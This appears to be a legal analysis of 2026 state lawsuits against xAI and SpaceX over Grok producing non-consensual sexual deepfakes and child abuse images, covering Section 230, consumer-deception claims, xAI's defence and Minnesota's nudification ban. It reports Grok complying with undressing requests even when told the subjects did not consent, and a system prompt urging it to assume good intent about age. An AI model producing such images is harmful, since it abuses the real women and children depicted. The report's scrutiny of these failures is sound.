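On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia became the first US states to sue over Grok's images, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action. The two states coordinated their suits and hired the same outside law firm.

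### Whether the weak safeguards were deliberate

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The best evidence for this in Rankin's account is Grok's published system prompt (the standing instructions that guide the model), which told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

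Somebody at xAI had to write these instructions, whereas a filter can miss things by accident. The instructions have some logic, since people often call adult women "girls". But doubt about someone's age is a good reason for a tool that can make sexual images to refuse. OpenAI tuned its own classifier to treat doubtful cases as children.

Other parts of Virginia's case look weaker. Jones cites xAI's promise that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", but xAI made that promise at the outset, when Grok was only a text chatbot. The Record reports that Virginia also treats Grok's advertised "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew it could make abuse images, though a slogan about a chatbot's personality is weak evidence of that. The internal warnings that The Washington Post described would be much better evidence, if the states can obtain them.

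Oregon sued under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act, calling some of the companies' practices "unconscionable" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The state alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, adequate filters for prompts and images, independent evaluation, and effective monitoring of how people got round its restrictions. The companies will presumably argue that the filters were adequate, because xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had filtered both requests and finished images before the crisis.

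Oregon also cites the companies' reports of suspected child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which rose by 88%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. These figures combine xAI's reports with those of X Corp., which can concern anything on the network, so the rise is weaker evidence about Grok than it first appears. In a July court filing, xAI counted 73,604 reports so far in 2026. If both sources count reports in the same way, at least 66% of January's total came from X Corp. The companies were also searching X more thoroughly for such material in January, which would tend to increase the number of reports.

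### Whether the companies misled consumers

Virginia alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about stopping Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. It says users could still make such images with the standalone app and website. X's wording gives the companies a defence, because the editing clause of the pledge named only the @Grok account. None of the tests published by May clearly showed that account breaking the pledge's editing clause.

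But a literally true statement can still mislead. Professional reporters disagreed about what the pledge covered, so an ordinary reader could easily have concluded that Grok no longer undressed anyone. X's April statement about "our tools" is broader and so easier to challenge. Oregon also relies on X's "zero tolerance" policy towards child sexual exploitation. The companies could answer that the policy describes how they treat offenders and doesn't promise that every filter works.

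As Rankin notes, both states' complaints rely heavily on news investigations, so they don't independently confirm what the reporters found. The suits may produce new evidence later, when the states can demand internal messages and usage records.

The states also allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images. They need this claim because courts use injunctions to prevent future violations, and a judge may see little reason to grant one if the companies have already fixed the problem. There is little public evidence from the autumn, and the Guardian's small experiment in October had a mixed result.

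Virginia asks for $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. The total depends on what counts as one violation. For ten misleading statements, the companies would owe $25,000, but if the court counted each of 100,000 misled consumers as a violation, they would owe $250 million. Both states also want the companies to surrender the profits from the alleged violations, which will be difficult to calculate because nobody has published what Grok's sexual content earns.

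### Section 230 and images made by a company's own model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on X, the victim can generally sue the user but not X. However, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider under the law, so a company that helps create a picture can lose the protection for it even if a user also helped.

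xAI could argue that the user supplies everything that makes a deepfake unlawful, namely the photo and the instruction, and that Grok is a neutral tool like any photo editor. A federal appeals court drew a relevant line in 2008, in a case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. It held that the law protects a site that offers neutral tools, but not one that contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

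Grok seems to fall on the unprotected side of that line because the model generates the harmful part of a nudified picture, the naked or barely dressed body. The user's words, such as "remove her clothes", don't contain that image. The Canadian commissioner reached a similar conclusion under a different law, holding that the user's role did not remove the companies' responsibility.

X Corp. is in a stronger position because, when a user uploads a Grok picture to X, the company is hosting someone else's post, which the law was written to protect. X Corp. might even claim protection for the @Grok account's replies, because xAI operates that account and is legally a separate company. A judge might be reluctant to accept this, since the two companies have the same owner and built the tool into the site together.

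Many plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over something other than publishing. St. Clair's product liability claim is an example, and her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has been a leader in making such arguments against technology companies, The Verge reports. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue the company behind Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged the reckless driving that killed their sons. The court allowed the suit because it concerned the app's design, not anything users had published.

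Baltimore and the two states rely partly on the companies' own statements, which no user provided. That approach can also fail. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe despite numerous scam apps, holding that Section 230 barred the claims. The plaintiffs may revise that suit and try again. Their complaint also concerned apps made by other people, whereas xAI made Grok.

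By early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects xAI in any of the Grok cases.

### The company's defence

xAI, by then called SpaceXSI, answered the two states on the day they sued. In the statement that Silverman quotes, it blamed people who had knowingly broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said that it screens every prompt and checks every finished picture, and that its protections are designed to refuse requests for explicit images of minors or real people. It also called for the prosecution of anyone who tries to create such material.

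Some users worked hard to get round the filters, but others simply asked for the images. In Reuters' test, Grok complied with most requests even though the reporters had said the people shown did not consent. The company describes its filters in the present tense, so its description doesn't address allegations about December 2025. The company also promises only to refuse "explicit" images, which may not include a picture of a classmate in underwear.

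The point about the terms of service is accurate. xAI's July court filing, quoted by Techdirt, lists a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons" and on altering someone's image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. This goes further than the ban on pornographic likenesses that the Canadian commissioner quoted. A user who breaks these rules is clearly at fault. But a stranger's promise to follow them does not protect the woman in the photo. A design claim also depends on whether xAI should have expected people to break them.

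xAI made the July filing in a suit against one of its own users, whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. It relies on an indemnity clause, a term under which the user agrees to cover the company's losses, and wants him to pay for the lawsuits that his victims bring against xAI. This gives the company a way to recover money, but it doesn't rebut the victims' claims. An indemnity settles who bears the cost if the victims win, whether or not Grok was badly designed. Under Texas law, a company also generally can't pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the contract expressly provides for it. In any case, few individuals could pay a large award.

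In the same filing, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and that its reports to the national center had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The other reports may still have been useful, since investigations take time and several reports may concern the same person.

Oregon alleges that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since 2025, and that fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. In the Wyoming case, the plaintiffs allege that xAI sent the center only the original photo of the girl, and that it didn't respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address information that could have identified her stepfather. If these allegations are true, they weaken the company's claim that it works effectively with the police. Even a perfect report reaches the police only after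 someone has tried to make the picture, and often after Grok has made it. Enforcement against users is worthwhile, but it is a poor answer to the charge that Grok should have refused to make the images.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first US state to ban nudification technology on websites and apps, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect (Fortune, 2026). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment right to free speech. The US Justice Department supported xAI, arguing that the law goes much further than federal law and could stifle AI (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). Some free-speech groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, also thought parts of the wording went too far.

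Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continues, in an order that Klasfeld reported on 4 September. He noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, and that Minnesota had concluded that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". That was the legislature's judgment, not a finding that Grok is defective, but it rejects the approach that much of xAI's defence depends on. Frank found that xAI had not shown that the law would cause it irreparable harm, and he left the free-speech question for later, so xAI could still defeat the law. In the meantime, a platform that lets users nudify images faces a fine of up to $500,000 per violation.
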